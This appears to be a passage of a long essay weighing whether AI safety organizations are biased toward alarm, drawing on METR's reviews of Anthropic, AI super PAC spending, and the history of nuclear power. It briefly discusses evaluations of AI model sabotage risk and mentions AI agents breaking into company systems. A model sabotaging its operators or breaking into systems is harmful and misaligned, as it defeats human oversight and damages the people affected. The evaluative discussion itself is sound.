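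Since then the evidence has become much stronger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' AI research abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In about sixteen months METR went from reporting a slowdown to reporting rapid progress, and AI did improve enormously in that time. An honest measuring organization would change its reports in this way. We would learn more from seeing how METR responded to several years of reassuring results, but there haven't been any.

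### When evaluators called the risk low

METR has also agreed with an AI company that its models were safe enough. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe. METR saw drafts with and without redactions and accepted the conclusion. In March 2026 it reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

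In a third review, from May 2026, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An evaluator that wanted to raise the alarm could have reported only that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

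These verdicts are evidence against a bias towards alarm. They are much weaker evidence that METR is unbiased, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission to do such work and Anthropic would want a favourable review. When METR (2026) assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

The people involved also know one another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed in October 2025, has four main authors, including Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Joe Carlsmith followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he describes the research team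 he had led at the funder, which investigated the beliefs behind its grants. An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

A team that begins with that list may be inclined to confirm it. But Carlsmith says the team wrote its reports so that a reader who distrusted the funder could check the reasoning and point out mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote two of those reports, now works at METR. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026), she judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had probably passed that threshold already. She said she had not worked on the report or seen the redacted parts.

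Moves like these weaken the idea that staff must keep warning about AI to earn a living, since the best-known of them can find work at the companies. They also tempt staff to avoid offending a possible future employer. And people who change jobs can carry a mistaken belief from one small team to the funder, the evaluator and the company, where it may look like agreement among three independent bodies.

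### Criticizing Anthropic

Other safety organizations have judged Anthropic more harshly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, has downgraded it three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it calculates the ratings. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

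The downgrades are some evidence that Tallinn's money has not bought Anthropic good marks. But Anthropic still ranks first, and the scores alone can't show whether it deserves to, or whether it would have scored 1.5 under a different funder. Someone who suspects safety organizations of alarmism would also expect the low marks that every company received.

The Center for AI Safety made a much more public attack on Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

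The Center had earlier received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors hold a large stake in Anthropic through a nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving also signed, although his organization, Resolution, had received the largest AI safety grant the same funder has ever made. Both were criticizing a company whose success would give their funder more to spend. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety groups would lose too much money by harming Anthropic. They may have expected a statement to do little harm. If so, they were right, since the shares rose on their first day of trading.

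The statement is a weaker reply to the accelerationists, who would expect a safety organization to call an AI company unsafe. But it is awkward for them because some of them signed it. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, next to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The signatories can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical and still disagree about what would make AI safe.

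The Center was not entirely straightforward about its part in this. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition of prominent figures in signing the statement. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort.

These verdicts are hard to use as a test of bias because safety organizations have two opposite interests. Harsh verdicts fit an interest in alarm, and mild ones fit an interest in AI shares or in access to the companies. Someone determined to find corruption can therefore attribute almost any verdict to one of them. METR's slowdown trial is unusual because it fits neither interest.

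### Warnings that went beyond the evidence

Safety researchers have also issued warnings that their evidence could not support. The most disputed concern the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to make biological weapons. For the 2023 paper *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, Gopal and colleagues asked participants to pretend to be terrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus, using Meta's Llama 2 model and a copy with its safeguards removed. The altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models in future would enable more people to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the models' safeguards.

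The experiment had no comparison group that used only the internet, so nobody could tell whether the model had given the participants anything they would not have found with a search engine. That is the main thing a legislator would need to know before restricting such models.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 study by researchers at the policy institute RAND, compared teams that planned an attack using only the internet with teams that also had an AI model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for work on AI, so this was another reassuring result from an organization that shares a funder with many of the groups giving the warnings.

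The earlier paper's prediction may still be right, because it was about future models and the ones in both experiments are now obsolete. But the paper was wrong to present an experiment that could not measure the added danger as support for a confident conclusion about it. A certifier who reasoned that way could keep a restriction in place for years by pointing to frightening things a model can say, without asking how much danger the model adds.

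Many other warnings can't be scored. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause and no disaster has wiped out humanity, but the letter gave no probability or date for one. Evan Hubinger gave both when he estimated a chance of more than one in ten within ten years, but if 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, he can still say he always thought survival more likely.

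### The verdict that nobody has given

Reassuring verdicts are almost as hard to check as warnings. Suppose an evaluator rates twenty models as very low risk, but each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. There would still be an 82 percent chance that none of them did. If each model's risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 98 percent. Years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish a good evaluator from one who underestimated the risk tenfold.

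The cases above are also few, and they are the ones that made news or that someone on one side found useful. A fair test would start with every prediction and verdict that safety organizations have published, including the dull ones. Someone without a stake would then score them against outcomes and against what AI companies and accelerationists were saying at the time. The test would also need to cover studies that the organizations started but never published, where a bias towards alarm would be easiest to hide.

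No safety organization has yet had to certify that a restriction on AI should end, so even a complete record would lack the most relevant case. METR's reviews of Anthropic's models come closest, but Anthropic had already released those models, so METR could call the risk very low without taking responsibility for their release.

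## Are the accusers any less interested?

Some of the people who accuse safety organizations of self-interest have a large stake in avoiding restrictions on AI. Marc Andreessen, who wrote that AI safety researchers are paid to be doomers, co-founded a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI. David Sacks, who blamed a few billionaires for American distrust of AI, founded a venture capital firm too. Since 2025 Andreessen and a few allies have spent heavily on politics, which is what Sacks accused the safety movement's donors of doing.

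### Leading the Future and its allies

Their main political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the group's method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, used it against candidates who wanted tougher rules, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties.

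Sacks's complaint about a few rich donors fits Leading the Future's network even better than it fits the safety movement. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. By July 2026 the three committees had raised $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These four people supplied about 99 percent of the disclosed money.

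The rest of the money promised at the launch may never have arrived, or it may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It is also hard to see where the money goes. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on money in politics, alleged that American Mission and Think Big had sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

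Another group, Innovation Council Action, campaigns to remove "red tape" from AI. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Utah company filing showing that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The filing doesn't prove that Sacks directs the group, but if a safety organization had the same relationship with an evaluator, accelerationists would reasonably want to know.

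Meta has its own committees, including Forge the Future, which works in Texas. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) attributed $1.9 million of spending to Meta as of 22 June. The election was still more than four months away, so the final figure is probably higher.

The safety side also has money. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit many times more in 2026 than the industry's super PACs spent on the election. But most of that pays for research and training, and most safety organizations could not legally have campaigned in the election themselves, because American charities may not support or oppose candidates.

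### What the two sides spent in 2026

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections as of 6 November. Opponents of regulation spent $27.9 million, and safety groups and what Gage calls AI populists spent the other $44.4 million. The populists worry less about the technology than about who controls it, and their funders include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic party donors.

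Other counts are higher. Hashim and Irwin put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million by mid-October, already more than Gage's figure for the whole industry side three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites White's total of $79 million. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), implies about $80 million, since it puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million. But even if opponents of regulation had spent the entire difference between $72.3 million and $80 million, their total would be under $36 million, still less than the safety and populist groups spent.

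Gage's figures come from the newsletter Transformer's tracker of federal filings, so they leave out state races, lobbying and most issue advertising. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due at the FEC on 3 December and may change the totals.

### Anthropic's money

The largest safety network, Public First, also depends on an AI company. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections, but this restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a group that can use Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigning.

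Those other donors are mostly anonymous. In April a leader of Public First Action told Axios that it had more than $50 million in cash, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic, then its only disclosed donor, had given $20 million, so at least $30 million must have come from donors the group had not named. By July the nonprofit had passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

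Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as arms of one industry and counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to them and similar groups. This usefully corrects the idea that the election was a contest between the industry and its critics. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules and may also expect to cope with them better than smaller rivals, as the bootleggers did with Sunday closing laws. The charge of self-interest is stronger against Anthropic's political giving than against a research nonprofit's grants, because a company can profit directly from a rule.

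### Why the safety side spent more

This result looked unlikely in July, when Citation Needed showed Leading the Future's three committees with $51.2 million still available and Public First's with nothing. The industry's network lost the spending contest partly by choice, since it ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

Much of the gap came from one race. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, around a third of what the safety and populist groups spent all year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

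Then donors on the industry side began to back out. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. OpenAI's top-donating staff had gone further and given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*.

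Voters were also turning against the industry. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer, and many towns were fighting new data centres. On election day, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's main mistake was to bet on light regulation when most voters wanted more. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and suggests the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

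Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much each side had at stake. The investors in Leading the Future had no less to lose in October than in June, but they had less reason to think advertising would help. The effect of either side's spending is also hard to determine. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered, but all three candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates in both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost.

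### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, asking who funded them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute and Ekō, which both later gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence, and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety law.

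OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, denied any connection with Musk or Meta, the two rivals OpenAI suspected.

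OpenAI was entitled to find out whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying for a campaign against it, but asking about his money would have been enough. Tyler Johnston, the founder of another group, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had also demanded his organization's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Answering such a demand takes lawyers and time, which is a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for a company of OpenAI's size. Encode's Nathan Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". Whatever OpenAI intended, other small groups had a new reason to be careful about criticizing it.

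### Ten thousand tweets

Johnston later studied the accusers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the outlet Model Republic, Johnston describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR.

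All nine became more common immediately after the resignation. Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and their political operatives had produced or amplified much of the criticism. The group included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House. He also found frequent critics with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype.

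The study shows that people with a stake in AI were prominent among the critics, but it is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. A resignation that attracts over 100 million views will set off a burst of argument whether or not anyone organizes it. Johnston also began by searching for hostile posts, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. One of the lines of attack he identifies, that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument that doesn't require questioning anybody's motives.

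Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and runs Model Republic. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and argues only that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much". If so, the accusers are hypocritical but could still be right about safety organizations.

A later investigation by the same outlet has firmer evidence. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell followed tracking links in social media posts to Urban Legend, a company that pays influencers for clicks. He identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and over 80 influencers who had probably received money for them. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation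 Council Action. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

Dowdell inferred most of the payments from the links, and Urban Legend declined to comment. But readers can check the links, so his own allegiance matters much less. They can't check Pirate Wires' claim that a public relations firm managed Coxon's interviews, because its sources are unnamed.

### How much should a stake count?

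Both sides have interests, and people on each side use the other's interests as a reason not to listen. A worked example with invented figures shows how much weight to give a biased witness.

Suppose 20 percent of new AI systems are dangerous, and an outside body examines each one and either warns about it or clears it. A neutral body warns about 90 percent of the dangerous systems and 20 percent of the safe ones. An alarm-prone body warns about 99 percent of the dangerous systems and 80 percent of the safe ones.

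Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The neutral body warns about 180 dangerous systems and 160 safe ones, so 180 of its 340 warnings are correct, or about 53 percent. The alarm-prone body warns about 198 dangerous systems and 640 safe ones, so only 24 percent of its 838 warnings are correct. The same method gives the chance of danger after an all-clear:

| | Neutral body | Alarm-prone body |
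|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| After a warning | 53% | 24% |
| After an all-clear | 3% | 1.2% |

A warning from the alarm-prone body is weak evidence of danger, because it warns about nearly everything. Its approval is stronger evidence of safety than the neutral body's, because a system that satisfies such a suspicious examiner is very likely to be safe. If safety organizations are as biased towards alarm as accelerationists think, their refusal to call AI ready should carry little weight, but if they agreed that it was ready, that would be strong evidence.

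That agreement would also be rare, because the alarm-prone body approves only 162 of the 1,000 systems, compared with 660 for the neutral one. It holds back 640 safe systems, so anyone who waited for its approval would have excellent assurance of safety but lose most of the benefits of AI.

The value of its approval depends especially on its missing only 1 percent of dangerous systems. If it missed 5 percent, its all-clear would leave a 6 percent chance of danger, twice as much as the neutral body's. To do better than the neutral body, it has to miss fewer than 2.5 percent, and being alarmist doesn't by itself ensure that. A body that warns often because it looks hard for danger might manage it, but one that warns from habit, without examining the system closely, would not. A body that sometimes keeps quiet to please a company that gives it access or a donor who owns AI shares might not either.

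### When an investor gives the warning

The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who profit from AI. An investor might warn about half of the dangerous systems and only 2 percent of the safe ones, because each warning lowers the value of his shares. If 20 percent of systems are dangerous, his warning raises the chance that a particular system is dangerous to 86 percent. His all-clear lowers it only to 11 percent, because he also gives one to half of the dangerous systems. Reassurance from Andreessen is weak evidence for the same reason that a warning from a safety group that is quick to raise alarms is.

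Musk relied on this kind of reasoning in September 2026. When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI say that their own models are very dangerous, he said, "I think we should believe them." Legum (2026), who reported the remark in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, was less convinced. Amodei had just called for AI companies to slow down, but Legum considered his proposals fairly toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

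Legum's objection matters because an investor's warning is strong evidence only if it goes against his interests. If warnings make his products look powerful or encourage rules that hurt his rivals, he might warn about 40 percent of safe systems instead of 2 percent. A warning from him would then raise the estimated chance of danger to only 24 percent, about as much as one from the alarm-prone body. Amodei's warnings could be weak or strong evidence, depending on whether they lead to rules that protect Anthropic or to a severe slowdown.

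Some people, such as Coxon, clearly lost money by giving warnings. The OpenAI employees who gave money to support Bores opposed their company's president on an issue that could affect the company's value. Neither example shows that these people are right about AI, but a desire for money is a very poor explanation for what they did.

### Equal suspicion, unequal arguments

Even if everyone in this dispute has an interest, their claims are not necessarily equally likely, because other evidence may strongly favour one side. Suppose that, in the example, the alarm-prone body warns about a system and the investor whose warnings would cost him money says it is fine. If they judged it independently, the chance of danger falls from 20 percent to about 14 percent. If an observer trusts neither of them and ignores both, it stays at 20 percent. Treating the two claims as equally likely would put it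 at 50 percent, which is too high in either case.

Interests matter most when people ask to be believed on their own authority, and much less when they give reasons that others can check. The 2023 experiment on AI and pandemic viruses would have been just as weak if a chip company had paid for it, and anyone can check Nirit Weiss-Blatt's totals for safety funding without knowing her motives. Leading the Future's donors would profit from a single national set of AI rules, but they may be right that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies, and an economist could estimate that burden regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

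The two sides don't differ in sincerity either. Andreessen may have invested in AI because he believes it will save lives, and many safety researchers took their jobs because they believe it could kill people. People on both sides chose work that fit their existing beliefs, and each side's money now depends on those beliefs being at least partly right.

The accusers' own stake doesn't show that safety organizations have none. But it does undermine a proposal that accelerationists sometimes seem to make, which is to disqualify safety organizations from judging AI and leave the decision to the companies and their investors. If a financial interest disqualifies safety organizations, it also disqualifies Andreessen and Brockman.

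## Did anti-nuclear groups keep nuclear power from growing?

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as a warning about AI. In their account, campaigners frightened the public about a useful technology, helped to hold it back for decades, and kept opposing it after climate change had made the case for it much stronger. In a typical version, Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) argues that coal plants killed more people every year than nuclear power has in its whole history, yet regulators obstructed nuclear power while no precautionary rule stopped coal. The comparison with coal is broadly right, because air pollution kills so many people. But the precedent counts against AI safety organizations only if the campaigners made a large difference and kept their position after the evidence had turned against it.

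### From scenery to safety

American nuclear power had few organized opponents at first. President Eisenhower promoted civilian atomic energy in a 1953 speech, and in 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". According to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out* (2016), the industry got a major boost in 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant from General Electric.

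The Sierra Club did not oppose reactors in general. When the utility PG&E planned a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California, David Pesonen, a law student who edited for the club part-time, led the opposition and criticized nuclear power itself. The club's board would object only to the loss of a scenic coast, according to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, so Pesonen left and formed his own organization. He lost in the state Supreme Court, but PG&E withdrew in 1964 after it emerged that the plant would sit over the San Andreas Fault, which showed that the safety concerns about that site were justified.

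PG&E also bought land in the Nipomo Dunes, which the Sierra Club wanted to preserve. The club asked it to find another site, and after consulting the club's president, PG&E chose Diablo Canyon, farther up the coast. The club's board backed the resulting resolution 9 to 1 in May 1966, according to the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967). The deal then split the club. Members voted on it in several referendums, and the regional chapter broke in two and the executive director, David Brower, resigned, according to New Times' *After Diablo back to the land*.

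Brower founded Friends of the Earth in 1969, with early money from Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Supporters of nuclear power often mention this gift, and Anderson looks like one of Yandle's bootleggers, since oil competed with uranium as a fuel for power stations. But more than half of American oil went into transport, and Brower had fought over Diablo Canyon before he had Anderson's money. The gift may have helped the group start sooner or grow larger without determining its views.

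In the 1970s opponents turned to the courts and to licensing hearings. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider the environmental effects of reactors properly, and the ruling held up many licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the emergency cooling systems during long hearings in 1972 and 1973, and the commission tightened its rules. In December 1974 the Sierra Club's board came out against all new power reactors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the government issued no more construction permits for decades.

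### Why the orders stopped

Utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered in the United States, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain all of these cancellations. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) found that about 40 percent of them came before 1979, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) repeated the 40 percent figure for all cancellations between 1960 and 2010. This timing is weaker evidence about the campaigners' effect, because they were already in court years before the accident.

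Electricity demand is better evidence. It grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s and by about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that demand would keep growing at 7 percent, which would double it in about ten years. They normally want 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the margin stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order another large plant, even if nobody protested.

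Interest rates also peaked at around 20 percent at about the time of the accident. Nuclear plants suffer badly from high rates because owners borrow heavily for years before they sell any power. Suppose that a utility spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and pays compound interest until the plant opens:

| Interest rate | Total cost after 6 years | Total cost after 12 years | Cost of the delay |
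|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.16 billion | $1.36 billion | $0.20 billion |
| 10% | $1.35 billion | $1.87 billion | $0.52 billion |

The same six-year delay costs more than two and a half times as much at the higher interest rate, so a lawsuit that was a nuisance in 1968 could ruin a project in 1980. Because the two factors compound each other, advocacy and interest rates can't be given separate shares of the blame that add up to 100 percent.

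Koomey and Hultman also mention a 1978 law that opened the power market to independent producers, which shifted the risk of overruns from customers to investors. They conclude that slow demand, interest rates and the industry's own problems together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. They acknowledge that regulators may have gone too far in some cases.

In a 2024 working paper, Poberejsky and Gex argue instead that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American fleet, and that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by displacing fossil fuels. They start from the old government goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which assumed that electricity demand would grow 7 percent a year. At that rate, demand would have been about six times as large in 2000 as in 1973, but at 3 percent it would have only slightly more than doubled. Utilities seem very unlikely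 to have built anything close to 1,000 reactors. Weak demand explains why they stopped ordering reactors, but it doesn't show that stopping was good for the public, because new reactors could still have replaced coal plants and saved many lives.

### Why each reactor cost more

If campaigners did much to slow the growth of nuclear power, it was probably by making reactors more expensive. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of power leaving 99 American reactors. They found that some cost forecasts for new reactors were far more optimistic than this record justified.

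Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus then collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of the world's total. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes their 2016 study, which treats the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea. If nuclear power doesn't have to become more expensive, something must have gone wrong in America, and campaigners are one possible cause. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, which wants more nuclear power.

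Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the original study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if plants were built in one night. The study's total for France was €73 billion, but the full cost including interest was €106 billion. Its figures for South Korea came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. In their reading, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country.

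France is the most important case because its large anti-nuclear movement achieved almost nothing. If costs rose there anyway, campaigners can't be the main reason reactors tend to become more expensive. They may still help explain why American costs rose so much faster.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied why American plants became more expensive to build. Each time total American capacity doubled, the cost of a plant more than doubled. For three of the four main standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Much of the rest of the trouble was on the building site. According to interviews from the period, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours,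 mostly because they lacked tools or materials, or because too many crews were working in the same place.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also broke down the rising cost of one component, the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work account for roughly 30 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017, redesign for another 30 percent, and falling performance on site for about 40 percent. Some of the redesign was also for safety, so safety rules account for more of the increase than the 30 percent from inspections and checks. The building is only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant.

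Many of the rules came from accidents and defects rather than from campaigning. A fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and in 1981 it emerged that builders had reversed pipes at Diablo Canyon in a way that virtually disabled its earthquake protection. The industry had caused some of its own problems by starting construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, gives the best argument on the other side. He accepts that utilities gave up reactors mainly for economic reasons, but argues that politics partly created those reasons, because lawsuits and protests helped cause delays and stricter requirements. He is right that the economic and political explanations are compatible, but nobody has measured how much of the extra cost the campaigners caused. Bad management can also ruin a project when campaigners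 play little part. The owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion, long after the mass protests had ended.

### Similar movements, different results

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared anti-nuclear movements with similar aims in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He sorted the countries by how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well the government could carry them out. The United States was open to outsiders and weak at carrying out policy, so opponents could use hearings and courts to slow projects down. France gave outsiders little influence and was strong at carrying out policy, and it kept building. On this account, American campaigners owed much of their effect to a system that let many people delay projects.

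Kolb compared the reactors that 18 countries had planned with those they built and kept, up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Stronger anti-nuclear movements were not, by themselves, associated with larger cuts in those plans. Splits among leading politicians mattered most, and hostile public opinion helped. Open institutions helped only in countries that already had reactors. The results are fragile with so few countries. His measure also counts planned reactors that utilities dropped because of weak demand, so it may overstate the movements' effect. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy.

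The German court cases show how a small group can have influence once politicians disagree. A 1976 law allowed a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that current science required, and judges had to decide what that meant. Lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich. But Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, instead of the 6.1 it would have cost without court delays and changing safety requirements. French courts had no comparable law to apply and mostly dismissed such cases.

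Reactions to nuclear power depended surprisingly little on evidence about the danger. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) compared how several countries reacted to fallout from Chernobyl. In Kehl, on the German side of a Rhine bridge, officials forbade children to play on the grass and nobody ate the lettuces. On the French side, officials declared very similar lettuces harmless. Protest surged in Germany, where a campaign against a reprocessing plant was already under way and the political parties were divided, but hardly changed in France or the Netherlands.

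### Diablo Canyon and Germany

Campaigners played a more direct part in some later closures. In June 2016 PG&E agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council, other environmental groups and labour unions to close Diablo Canyon when its licences ran out in 2024 and 2025, and to replace its power with energy efficiency and renewables. PG&E had its own reasons, since customers were moving to other suppliers and solar power was reducing the need for a plant that ran all day. But the groups had wanted the plant closed for years, and they helped write the terms.

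In 2022, California legislators reversed the plan to close Diablo Canyon, voting to keep it open until 2030 and offering PG&E a loan of up to $1.4 billion. The state's immediate worry was a shortage of power. It had suffered blackouts in a heatwave two years earlier, and the plant supplied nearly a tenth of its electricity. Friends of the Earth, which had grown out of a dispute over Diablo Canyon more than fifty years earlier, went to court to hold PG&E to the original agreement to close the plant, and lost.

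In Germany, the Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear protests, joined a national government in 1998, and that government negotiated a gradual phase-out with the utilities. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but after the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, it shut almost half of them at once and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. Decades of campaigning had made that decision popular. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

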